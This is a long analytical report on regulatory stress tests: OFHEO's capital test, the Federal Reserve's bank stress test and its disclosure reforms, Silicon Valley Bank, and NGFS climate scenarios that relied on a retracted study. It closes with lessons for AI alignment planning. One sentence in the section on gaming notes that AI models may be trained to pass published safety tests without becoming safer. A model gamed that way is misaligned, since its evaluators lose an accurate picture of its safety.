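loss = 1 + 0.20 − 0.61 / *r*

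The 0.20 is the cost of foreclosing on the house and selling it, and *r* is the loan as a share of the house's current value. If the loan equals the value of the house, the company loses 59% of the balance. If the loan is 40% of the value, the formula gives a profit of about 32%. The test therefore counted some foreclosures as profitable, as OFHEO (2008) acknowledged, and those profits reduced the capital requirement.

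OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation-Loss Severity Amendments* (2007) proposed a correction that December. Fannie Mae objected that it had actually made money on 20% of such loans, in a sample where the borrower owed little and the house had lost value. OFHEO replied that the other 80% had lost money. The final version, in the Federal Register (2008), took effect on 25 June, less than seven months after the proposal. It would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement for the end of 2006 from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion, but both companies would still have passed. The mortgage insurers had also asked for a way to tell subprime loans from safer ones, but OFHEO left that for possible future rules.

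With a seven-month process, OFHEO could not have re-estimated the weights every quarter, but it could have done so every year or two. Frame and colleagues think politics discouraged it. The companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required the director to be replaced before the agency could spend the money. This would make any regulator cautious, but Frame and colleagues give no direct evidence that OFHEO wanted to update the model and held back.

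Congress rewrote the law on 30 July 2008, five weeks before the rescue. *Risk-based capital levels for regulated entities*, the current text in the U.S. Code, leaves the regulator to set the risk-based capital requirement in its own rules.

### Whether the companies exploited the test

A company that knows the scenario in advance can prepare for it and little else. Some commenters on the draft rule warned that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy cheap financial contracts that paid out only on the two official interest-rate paths, and asked for more paths. OFHEO answered that the companies could hedge any new path it wrote into the rule. It planned to run extra scenarios outside the rule and to use its supervisory powers if they revealed a weakness. This was sensible, but it relied on a weak agency being willing to overrule its own published test.

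*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier version of the three economists' study, argued that publishing the model let the companies take risks it did not capture, such as lending to people with poor credit histories. The companies did plan around the test, and in 2002 Falcon praised them for managing their business to meet it since the 1999 proposal.

The evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took on a lot of hidden risk is weaker. The 10th-percentile credit score of their new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, and loans with reduced paperwork made up only about a tenth of their holdings in early 2005. The 2015 study calls the loosening of standards modest. The outdated weights probably did more damage than any deliberate attempt to get around the test.

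## The Federal Reserve's annual bank stress test

OFHEO published every equation in its test and kept the same scenario for six years. The Federal Reserve instead wrote a new scenario every year for the large banks it supervises and kept much of the detail of its models secret, so banks could not arrange their lending around a test they already knew. In September 2026 it voted to give up most of that secrecy, after the banks had sued for a say in the test. The Fed expects outside scrutiny to improve its models, but critics expect the models to be fixed more slowly and the test to become easier.

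### From an invented recession to a capital requirement

Each year the Fed writes a "severely adverse scenario", a deep global recession described by quarterly paths for 28 economic variables. It has rules, which it calls guides, for how bad some of these variables must get. Unemployment and house prices have had guides for years. Fed staff proposed seven more in a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows this year's scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026).

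| Variable | Guide | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises 3 to 5 points, and to at least 10% | Rises 5.5 points to 10% |
| House prices | Fall 25% relative to incomes, or to their low after the 2007–09 crisis if that is lower | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% to 45% | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 40% to 60%, depending on the past year | Fall 58% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Falls 1 to 3 points | Falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |

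Several guides make the scenario harsher after good years. If share prices rose by *g* over the past year, the scenario cuts them by

50% + min(10%, *g*/2)

A fall of 58% therefore implies that shares had risen by about 16%. The Fed wants banks to build up capital during booms and does not want to demand more during a slump.

Twenty-one models then turn the scenario into results for each bank, as the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains. Some project losses on loans and investments, others income and costs, and the rest combine the results over nine quarters. The Fed assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same throughout, so no bank can pass by refusing to lend.

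In the 2026 test, 32 banks lost $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards. They earned $719 billion before those losses, and after setting aside about $10 billion more for loans likely to go bad later, they roughly broke even. Capital still fell before it recovered, because the losses came early and the income arrived gradually.

The Fed measures capital with the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money in a bank divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For the 32 banks together, this ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% and then rose to 12.7%. The drop of 1.6 points is about $200 billion on $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Every bank stayed above the legal minimum of 4.5%, and First Citizens came closest to it at 6.7%.

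The lowest point is what matters for a bank's requirement, because the Fed uses it to set the stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum:

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio) + planned dividends

A bank's buffer is the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus four quarters of dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of 2.5%. Goldman Sachs's ratio fell 2.9 points, from 14.3% to 11.4%. With dividends of 0.6% (an invented figure), its buffer would be 3.5%. Wells Fargo's ratio fell only 1.4 points, so with the same dividends the total would be 2.0%, and its buffer would be set at the 2.5% minimum.

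Twenty of the 32 banks lost less than 2.5 percentage points before dividends. Many of them would be at the floor, so a slightly milder scenario would not change their capital requirement.

### The flaw that stayed in the models

None of these results changed any bank's requirement, because in February the Federal Reserve (2026) had frozen the existing buffers until 2027, when it expects to have models that take account of public comments. It also ran the 2026 test on largely unchanged models, which still had one weakness it had already acknowledged.

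In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 the year before. According to Reg Report (2025), the Fed said the smaller drop was partly due to unintended volatility in its models, which it promised to fix. One problem is that the revenue models rely heavily on a bank's recent performance, so a bank that has just had a good year also does well in the imagined recession.

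In 2026 the fall was smaller again. Larger loan losses and smaller gains on bonds added 0.4 points to it, but higher projected interest income reduced it by 0.5 points. The Federal Reserve attributes the extra income partly to strong revenue in 2025 and partly to higher interest rates in the scenario, so some of the improvement probably reflects the flaw. It does not say how much of the income came from each source.

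The model changes in the memo by Aiken and colleagues would have left the result of the 2025 test almost unchanged. The new revenue models would have deepened the fall by 0.8 points, but changes to the other models would have made it 0.9 points shallower, mostly by reducing projected losses on loans and on operational failures such as fraud.

The order in which the Fed adopts such changes therefore matters. If it had made only the second group, the fall would have been 0.8 points instead of 1.7 on the staff's figures, and the test would have looked far easier even though each change was defensible. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to run its bank supervision, made a related complaint in his dissents in February. He objected that the Fed had adopted model changes that made the test milder and left out others that would have kept it realistic (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital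 Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). The Fed describes the changes it made as limited.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong direction for interest rates

The guide for Treasury yields only allows them to fall. In the 2022 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the ten-year Treasury yield dropped below 1%. During 2022, the Fed actually raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4% to fight inflation, and the ten-year yield rose from about 1.5% to almost 4%.

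Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups. Its deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid very little. When yields rise, existing bonds lose value, by approximately

change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield

where duration measures, in years, how long the investor waits for the bond's payments. The bank held about $91 billion of bonds that it meant to keep until they matured, with a duration of about six years. A rise of 2.4 points in yields cuts their value by about 14%, or $13 billion. The actual loss at the end of 2022 was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity. In the Fed's 2022 scenario, the same bonds would have gained value.

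On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The bank had never taken the Fed's test. Its average assets passed the $100 billion threshold in 2021, but transition rules would have delayed its first test until 2024, according to the Fed's own review of the failure, which Barr led and published in April 2023. The test would have come sooner under the rules in force before 2019. The review blamed the bank's managers first. They had removed hedges against rising interest rates because they were more worried about rates falling. When the bank's own model showed it had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions and kept the bonds. The review also blamed the Fed's supervisors, who were slow to see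 how serious the problems were and to force the bank to fix them.

The test would almost certainly have missed the problem even if the bank had taken it in 2022, and a scenario with rising rates might not have been enough to catch it. When banks calculate their regulatory capital, they don't deduct losses on bonds they intend to hold to maturity. Losses on bonds they might sell count only for the very largest banks and any others that opt in, which was still true in the 2026 test. The Fed also assumes an unchanged balance sheet, so its models leave out a run on deposits that forces a bank to sell its bonds. At best, a rising-rate scenario would have shown the bank's profits shrinking as it paid more for deposits. The Fed would have had to change the scenario, the treatment of bond losses and the assumption about depositors to detect the problem.

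The Fed has a reasonable argument for assuming that rates fall. Central banks usually cut rates in a recession. The Fed based its proposed guide for the five-year yield on four episodes of financial stress since the mid-1980s, when that yield fell by 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points. It left out earlier recessions because inflation was high and monetary policy was different then. Including recessions back to 1969 would have barely changed the average fall but widened the range.

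The bigger gap is that every episode in the sample is a recession. Silicon Valley Bank failed while the economy was growing, and a rule calibrated only on recessions can't include that kind of danger, however many recessions the Fed adds. The proposal also notes that falling yields reduce banks' interest income but raise the value of their long-term bonds, so a scenario with falling yields makes some banks look riskier and others, such as those with many long-term bonds, look safer.

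The Fed does use rising rates elsewhere in the test. Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock" to the assets they trade, and the 2026 shock paired high inflation with sharply higher Treasury yields. But the shock applies to trading positions, and Silicon Valley Bank's trouble came from bonds it had no plan to trade.

### Checking the models from inside

Before the Fed opened its models to the public, it relied mainly on independent model validation, in which people who did not build a model look for its flaws. Under guidance that the Fed and another bank regulator issued to banks in 2011, validators examine whether a model's theory and data make sense, monitor whether it still suits its purpose as conditions change, and compare its predictions with outcomes. The guidance calls the underlying principle "effective challenge" and says it depends on the reviewers'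 incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need influence because finding a flaw does little good if they can't get it fixed.

A strong validator should have blocked the kind of change Silicon Valley Bank made to its assumptions. The hardest part of validating the Fed's own models is comparing predictions with outcomes, because the severe scenario almost never happens. The Fed has good data from the 2007–09 crisis but little from any comparable event.

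Validating models one at a time can also miss problems in the combined system. GAO reported in 2016 that the Fed had not applied its principles for managing model risk to the complete system of stress-test models, whose combined output determined whether banks passed. If the staff's proposed changes are improvements, their figures for the 2025 test show that the old models overestimated both revenue and losses. The two errors largely cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the final capital ratio would have seen little wrong. They would not cancel out for a bank with unusually strong revenue and few loans.

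The Fed also runs exploratory scenarios, which estimate what would happen to banks in a different kind of crisis. It doesn't use the results to set capital, so it can test dangers that would be hard to justify in a binding rule. In February 2023, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, it announced an exploratory market shock with higher inflation and rising rates. The shock was applied to the trading books of the eight largest banks, so it would not have tested Silicon Valley Bank either. A year later the Fed ran two exploratory scenarios in which rates rose and banks suddenly had to pay more for deposits, and published the results only for the banks as a group.

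Someone at the Fed had evidently thought about rising rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed. But an exploratory result has no automatic consequence, and its value depends on whether supervisors follow up with the banks that did badly. Supervisors had already found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and had not acted on them quickly enough, which is a reason to doubt that one more warning would have prevented the failure.

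### Had the results become predictable?

In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared results for banks that took both the 2013 and the 2014 tests. Projected losses were almost perfectly correlated between the two years, even though a new scenario every year should keep banks from knowing what to expect. Correlations between the results of different scenarios within the 2014 test were also surprisingly high.

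Part of this is harmless. Loan portfolios change slowly, and some loans are riskier than others in any recession, so some differences between banks' losses are easy to predict without a secret model. In 2026, projected losses ranged from 0.7% of loans at Charles Schwab, which lends little on cards or to businesses, to 20.7% at the card lender Synchrony.

The similarity between scenarios is more worrying. If banks rank in nearly the same order under two scenarios, the second adds little information about which banks are vulnerable. The Fed's scenarios for 2025 and 2026 differ in many figures, such as the fall in output, which is 7.8% in 2025 and 4.6% in 2026. But both are global recessions in which unemployment reaches 10%, property prices collapse and interest rates fall. Changing the figures every year is a weak protection if the type of recession stays the same, which is why Glasserman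 and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

Banks have complained of the opposite problem, that their requirements change too much from year to year. Both complaints can be right, because it may be easy to predict how the banks will rank but hard to predict the size of each bank's losses, and so its buffer.

As Fed chair, Bernanke gave another reason for keeping the models secret. He warned in a 2013 speech that full disclosure might lead banks to adopt the Fed's models as their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which one mistake would affect every bank. Aiken and colleagues list the same danger among the drawbacks of publication. Direct evidence that banks copy the Fed's models is limited, partly because banks had never seen them in full.

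There is better evidence that the test made banks' lending more alike. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (2019) that the portfolios of tested banks grew more similar after 2011. Banks that did badly on the test tended to shift their portfolios toward those of banks that had done well. Individual banks became more diversified, but because they all diversified in the same way, the system became more concentrated. This happened even though the Fed had not published its full models.

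Some uniformity is unavoidable when one regulator tests every bank. In the 2026 test, at least eight banks, including PNC and HSBC's American business, have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. This is probably because the Fed applies a standard rate where it doesn't model a bank's cards separately. An error in that rate would affect the results of all these banks.

### How the models became public

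In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported that banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the Fed should have to seek public comment on its scenarios. The Fed issued its proposals in April and October 2025.

The October proposal included the models' equations and weights, their known limitations, and the alternatives the Fed had considered. It would also commit the Fed to seeking public comment on each year's scenario, and on any material change to a model before using it. Staff suggested counting a change as material if it would move any bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1. The repair to the revenue models would easily exceed both thresholds.

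The first round of comments on a scenario drew only five, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The final scenario was close to the draft, though the Federal Reserve (2026) reduced the shocks to some commodities and certain mortgage-backed securities.

Public comments led to two new provisions in the framework, which Michelle Bowman, who oversees supervision at the Fed, highlighted shortly before the final vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Fed's board approved the rules by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

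The final rules largely follow the proposals. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports one change that widens the test. Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger losses. The Fed also asked for comments on a better model of non-interest income.

From 2028, the Fed will average the last two years' results when it sets a bank's buffer. It expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly volatility of requirements, and simple arithmetic gives the same answer for averaging alone. Let *d*ₜ be the fall in a bank's capital ratio in year *t*. Without averaging, the buffer changes from one year to the next by *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₁. With averaging it changes by

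(*d*ₜ + *d*ₜ₋₁)/2 − (*d*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ₋₂)/2 = (*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₂)/2

Averaging two years of results halves the typical year-to-year change if results vary independently around a steady level. But real increases in risk take longer to show up. If a bank takes on riskier loans and the projected fall in its capital ratio grows from 3 percentage points to 5, the buffer initially reflects a fall of only 4. Barr opposed averaging because it would make the test less sensitive to emerging risks, according to PwC's summary in *Our Take* (2025).

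### Scrutiny against gaming

Publishing a scenario carries a different risk from publishing a model, because a bank that knows the scenario in advance can sell the assets that would do worst in it just before the Fed takes its snapshot of the balance sheet. Banks could have done this in the 2026 test, since the Fed proposed the scenario in October 2025 and took the snapshot at the end of December. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* gives no figures for how much banks adjusted, but it reports that one official acknowledged the risk and thought the frozen buffers had reduced it.

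Under the proposal, the Fed would take the snapshot on 30 September and publish the draft scenario around 15 October, so that by the time banks see the scenario, they can no longer change what the Fed will test. Banks can still guess at next year's scenario, and the guides make guessing easier.

Changing the date doesn't protect against a bank that studies the models, because the equations carry over from year to year. Suppose a published model projects losses of 9% on each of two kinds of loan, when the true figures in a recession would be 6% and 12%. If the riskier kind pays more interest, a bank can switch to it from the safer kind and double its real losses without changing its projected losses. The bank will look safe and unusually profitable to investors. AI developers who publish their safety tests have a similar problem, since they may train later models to pass those tests without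 making the models any safer.

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theoretical model, disclosure lets banks game the test, but secrecy can make them avoid worthwhile loans for fear of failing. Some disclosure may therefore be best even when the regulator knows banks will exploit it. The best amount depends on how keen banks are to take risks and how much damage a capital shortage would do.

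Secrecy also hides the regulator's mistakes. Outsiders found serious errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model because its code was public, and academics may find errors in the Fed's models the same way. Banks also have a fair claim to see the calculation that decides how much capital they must hold. But five comments on a scenario suggest that few people without a financial interest will look for errors, and banks have more reason to report a model that overstates their losses than one that understates them. If the Fed mostly hears about overstated losses, even valid corrections will gradually make the test easier.

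So far the clearest harm from publication has been delay. There is no good evidence yet that banks have exploited the published equations, but while the Fed waited for comments, it used a revenue model it knew to be flawed and kept old buffers in place. Barr had predicted that a comment process would "cause the tests to stagnate". The staff memo also conceded that the process could hold up important changes while risks grew in areas where the test was lenient. The first year of a new process may be unusually slow, and later changes should be smaller. Delay would be more dangerous if a new risk appeared suddenly, as rising rates did in 2022, because the Fed might need to change a model within weeks.

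American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reports that Barr would rather make the test non-binding, raise minimum capital requirements, and let supervisors vary the test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also said the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

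Banks would then have much less reason to game the test, and a weaker case for demanding a comment period before every change. But capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and supervisors would have to act on bad results themselves. The Fed could keep the binding test and still get part of the benefit by running unpublished exploratory scenarios every year, including some without a recession, and requiring any bank that does badly to explain what it will change.

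## Climate scenarios shared by central banks, and a withdrawn study behind them

The Fed writes its own recession scenarios. For climate change, many central banks instead use a shared set from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors founded in 2017. In November 2024, the NGFS began taking its estimates of economic damage from a single new study. The study's researchers retracted it thirteen months later.

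### From emissions to bank losses

Climate change can cost banks money through physical risk, meaning damage from heat, storms and floods, and transition risk, meaning the cost of moving away from fossil fuels. A flood may destroy a mortgaged house, or a carbon tax may bankrupt a company that borrowed to build a coal plant.

The 2024 edition has seven scenarios. In Current Policies, governments add nothing to their existing climate measures, and warming reaches 3.0°C above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century. In Net Zero 2050, governments cut net emissions to zero by mid-century, and warming ends at 1.4°C. In Delayed Transition, governments do nothing new until 2030 and then have to cut emissions abruptly.

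Each scenario passes through a chain of models, which Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, describe:

1. Modellers assume a path for population, economic growth and climate policy. Three separate models of energy and land use then work out how much the world emits.
2. A climate model called MAGICC turns the emissions into a global temperature.
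3. A damage function, an equation that links climate to economic output, turns the temperature into lost GDP.
4. A model of the world economy called NiGEM works out what else changes, including inflation and interest rates.
5. Supervisors and banks put these results into their own models of loans and investments.

An error in the damage function carries through to a bank's estimate of its losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has $10 billion of mortgages, 2% of its borrowers normally default, and it loses 30% of the balance on each default. Suppose also that each percentage point of lost GDP adds 0.2 percentage points to the default rate. A 5% loss of GDP then raises the bank's losses from $60 million to $90 million, and a 15% loss raises them to $150 million. If the bank used 15% when the right figure was 5%, its estimate of the extra losses is three times what it should be.

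### Why supervisors wanted a common set

Few supervisors could build this chain themselves. It needs climate scientists, energy modellers and economists, and a small country's banking supervisor may have only economists. The NGFS publishes its results online for free, with figures for individual countries.

Common scenarios also make results comparable. If Canadian and Singaporean banks report different losses under the same scenario, supervisors can learn something about the banks or how they model their loans. That is harder if each country writes its own scenario, because the difference may come from the scenarios. NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) calls the long-term set "a cornerstone for international comparability and consistency". It advises supervisors to use several scenarios and adapt them to local conditions.

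### A study that tripled the losses

The first edition, in 2020, used three damage functions based on different methods. From the second edition on, the NGFS used only one, by the economists Kalkuhl and Wenz. Ju and colleagues explain that the results already varied widely because of uncertainty about the climate, uncertainty within the damage estimate, and the use of several energy models.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They compared past weather with economic growth in regions within countries, whereas most earlier work had used national figures. They included daily temperature swings and extreme rainfall, and tested how long the damage lasts. They projected that climate change would leave incomes worldwide about 19% lower by mid-century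 than they would otherwise be.

The NGFS adopted their damage function seven months later. Projected GDP losses in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% under Net Zero 2050 and from 5% to 15% under Current Policies, compared with the previous edition (NGFS, 2024). These losses are relative to a world without climate change, so they do not mean that the economy shrinks. The scenarios assume that world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050, and a 15% loss would still leave $239 trillion.

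Most of the increase came from the assumption about how long damage lasts. If a hot year takes 0.2 percentage points off growth and growth then returns to its usual rate, income ends up 0.2% below its old path. If the hot year also takes 0.2 points off growth in each of the next ten years, income ends up about 2.2% lower. Kotz and his co-authors allowed for effects lasting up to ten years. Ju and colleagues call the persistence of climate damage "an unresolved question", so the size of the losses would still have been disputable if every figure in the study had been correct.

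The NGFS published a wide range around the new estimates and listed what they left out. But when it presented the new edition, it also told users that the scenarios "now more accurately reflect current reality".

### What the critics found

In August 2025, Nature published the first of two critiques, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025). The researchers had rerun the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. The Daily Herald reported that removing Uzbekistan changed the result dramatically, while removing any other country barely changed it. The data showed Uzbekistan's economy losing almost 90% of its output in 2000.

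That collapse never happened. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the apparent collapse to the figures for 1995–99, which came from a different source than the later ones. The earlier figures had mistakenly been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, so the switch between sources in 2000 looked like an economic collapse.

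One country can matter this much because a standard regression finds the line that minimises the sum of squared errors. A growth rate 90 percentage points off the line adds (90/3)² = 900 times as much to that sum as one 3 points off. If Uzbekistan's weather happened to be unusual at about the same time, the regression attributes much of the false collapse to the weather.

The second critique came from Christof Schötz, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself. He argued that the study had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. If regions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two in a group, the variance of a simple average would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent regions, so the margin of error should be about 2.3 times as wide. Schötz concluded that, with the proper correction, the study's results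 were not statistically significant, meaning that the data could not rule out a zero effect with the usual confidence. This does not show that the effect is zero.

Kotz and his co-authors corrected the Uzbek figures and dropped growth rates calculated across a change of data source. They also added a control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. Of the figures below, the one that excludes Uzbekistan comes from The Times of Central Asia and the others come from PIK.

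| Version of the study | Income loss by mid-century | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 11–29% |
| Original, leaving out Uzbekistan | 6% | Not reported |
| Authors' revision | 17% | 6–31% |

The revised estimate is surprisingly close to the original, given that leaving out Uzbekistan had cut the original by two-thirds. Correcting five years of figures is different from deleting a country, but the authors also changed their method, and PIK does not report how much each change contributed. PIK says that leaving Uzbekistan out of the revised analysis gives a result within the likely range. That is only mildly reassuring, because the range is now so wide that it also includes the critics' 6%.

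Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, reports that Schötz still considered his objection unresolved. He said the 500-kilometre limit misses that distant regions can move together because they belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations they found faded with distance.

The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

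### What the NGFS did, and who had used the figures

The NGFS first warned users in August 2025, in a notice on the NGFS (2024) page for the scenarios. It wrote that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That phrase fairly described the central estimate, but left out that the lower end of the range had fallen from 11% to 6%. By November the NGFS had dropped the phrase and told users to take the dispute into account.

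On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear it in mind when interpreting the 2024 results, but did not withdraw the figures. It promised an independent scientific committee to advise on future scenarios and a new method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026. In late October 2026, that edition was not among the latest items on the NGFS publications page.

Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, criticises the NGFS for leaving the figures in use. He also says Nature had known of the paper's flaws for more than 18 months. If so, its editors knew of them roughly five months before the NGFS edition came out, although the critiques did not appear until August 2025. Pielke has a point about the figures, because a warning label leaves each user to find a replacement, and the small supervisors who most needed a ready-made scenario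 are the least able to do that.

The NGFS specified that its estimates of physical damage from gradual warming depended on the study, as did any results that combined them with transition costs. Results for the transition alone were unaffected, as were the estimates for storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, which the NGFS had carried over from the previous edition. A bank that had used the 2024 edition only to test the effect of a carbon tax therefore did not need to redo its analysis.

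None of the supervisors' stress tests listed in Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* contained the retracted climate study's faulty estimates. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second edition of the NGFS scenarios in their tests, Singapore used the third, and Hong Kong and Japan used the fourth. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) may give the impression that stress tests around the world had relied on the study.

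The figures did spread in other ways. The research unit of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO repeated the higher loss estimates in *New NGFS scenarios*. In an article for AEI, a conservative American think tank, Pielke writes that the study itself reached the US Congressional Budget Office, the World Bank, the OECD and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. It is harder to establish how much any of their decisions depended on it.

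### Seven scenarios and one damage function

A supervisor who ran all seven scenarios through all three energy models would have had 21 sets of results, but every estimate of damage from gradual warming would have come from the same equation.

| Step | What the 2024 edition used | Number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Population and growth | A "middle of the road" path | 1 |
| Energy, land use and emissions | GCAM, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, REMIND-MAgPIE | 3 |
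| Temperature | MAGICC | 1, with a range |
| Damage from gradual warming | Kotz, Levermann and Wenz | 1, with a range |
| Wider economy | NiGEM | 1 |

The NGFS had kept three models for emissions but only one for damage, even though experts disagree widely about damage. The published range around the damage estimates did not make up for this, because it came from the same study. The range covered only the uncertainty that would remain if the study's data and method were sound, and Schötz's critique suggests it was too narrow even for that.

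A damage function that is too steep distorts the gaps between scenarios as well as the losses in each one. In that respect it is a worse error than the wrong baseline that Taylor warned about at the Bank of England, which left the gaps correct. Suppose the true losses are 2% of GDP in a cool scenario and 5% in a hot one, and the function triples both. The published losses are 6% and 15%, so avoiding the hot scenario appears to save 9% of GDP when it would save 3%. The results still look plausible because the hotter scenario shows more damage.

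### Whether climate losses are large

The Uzbek data show that one estimate was unreliable, but not that climate change would do little economic damage. With Uzbekistan excluded, the original method still projected a 23% loss of world output by 2100, down from 62%. Bearpark and colleagues noted that removing the country brought the study into line with earlier research. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* likewise argues that a dispute over the right figure does not remove the threat.

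The NGFS figures could also be too low. Damage functions of this kind rely on past weather, so they miss unrecorded extremes. They also leave out rising sea levels and tipping points such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that campaigns on the financial risks of fossil fuels, has accused the NGFS of making climate damage look minor. But the estimates also ignore future adaptation, which would reduce the losses. A supervisor who responded to the retraction by assuming that climate losses are small would again be placing too much confidence in a guess.

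### Several functions, better tests and version records

Using several damage functions would have made the problem easier to see. A supervisor who saw mid-century losses of 5%, 6% and 19% (invented figures) would have asked about the 19%. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of recommendations for finance, advises regulators to report ranges, give more weight to extreme outcomes and design their tests for deep uncertainty.

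But the functions would have to be reasonably independent. Wenz co-wrote both the function that the NGFS dropped in 2024 and the one that replaced it, and both rely on historical data, so averaging them would not fill the gaps they share. PIK also belongs to the group of institutes that builds the scenarios, and PIK's *NGFS VI* describes its work on the 2026 edition. This overlap is a good reason to have outsiders choose, or at least check, the next damage function. It is not evidence of favouritism, and one of the two critiques came from a PIK researcher.

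The Dutch central bank took a more independent approach in 2018. Its staff wrote four five-year scenarios, which varied by whether a sudden climate policy was introduced and whether energy technology had a breakthrough. None used a temperature or a damage function, so an error in the climate economics could not affect them. However, they can't address damage later in the century, and they used the NiGEM economic model, as the NGFS does, so any error in that model would affect both sets of scenarios.

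Waiting for critics would probably not have been enough. The critiques came almost 16 months after the study, so the NGFS would still have adopted it under a rule of waiting a year before using new research. Bearpark and colleagues later repeated the analysis leaving out each country in turn, and the NGFS would have done better to run that check before adopting the study. AI forecasters can test their sources the same way. For example, rerunning the AI Futures Project's November update without METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress would show how much the 2027 date depends on that estimate.

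Version records make errors easier to repair. *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2025), the study's public archive, lists the August revision as version 5, so anyone can see which files include the corrections. Users of the scenarios need similar records. If a bank reports only that it used "NGFS scenarios", readers can't tell whether its estimated losses came from the retracted study. Naming the edition, scenario and damage function would let the bank find every affected result and rerun it when a better estimate appears.

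## Which safeguards would work for alignment planning

When economists found the fault in the NGFS damage function, banks could rerun their estimates with another one. An alignment planner who learns in 2029 that a 2026 assumption was wrong may be too late to do the work that would have helped. Central banks also have legal mandates, permanent staff and the power to change interest rates at the next meeting, whereas alignment planners have few outcomes to learn from and usually evaluate their own work.

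These differences matter more for some safeguards than for others. For the safeguards in the last two rows of the table, the evidence comes from institutions that lacked them, which is weaker than evidence from institutions where they worked.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helped | What it needs | Does alignment planning have that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-post evaluation | Nobody knows whether the assumptions or the reasoning failed | The Bank of England traced errors to particular relationships and repaired some models, though its wage forecasts stayed poor for a decade | Dated predictions and outcomes | For benchmarks and revenue, but hardly at all for alignment |
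| Alternative scenarios | A plan works on only one path | A scenario the Bank had ready let it change its energy assumption within a quarter in 2022 | Staff time, and people who use the results | Several sets exist, but few plans use them |
| Stated responses to each scenario | Planners improvise or wait too long | Investors gave different interest rates for scenarios A, B and C, but no response covered the mix that arrived | Someone with the power to act | Each company can act, but nobody can commit them all |
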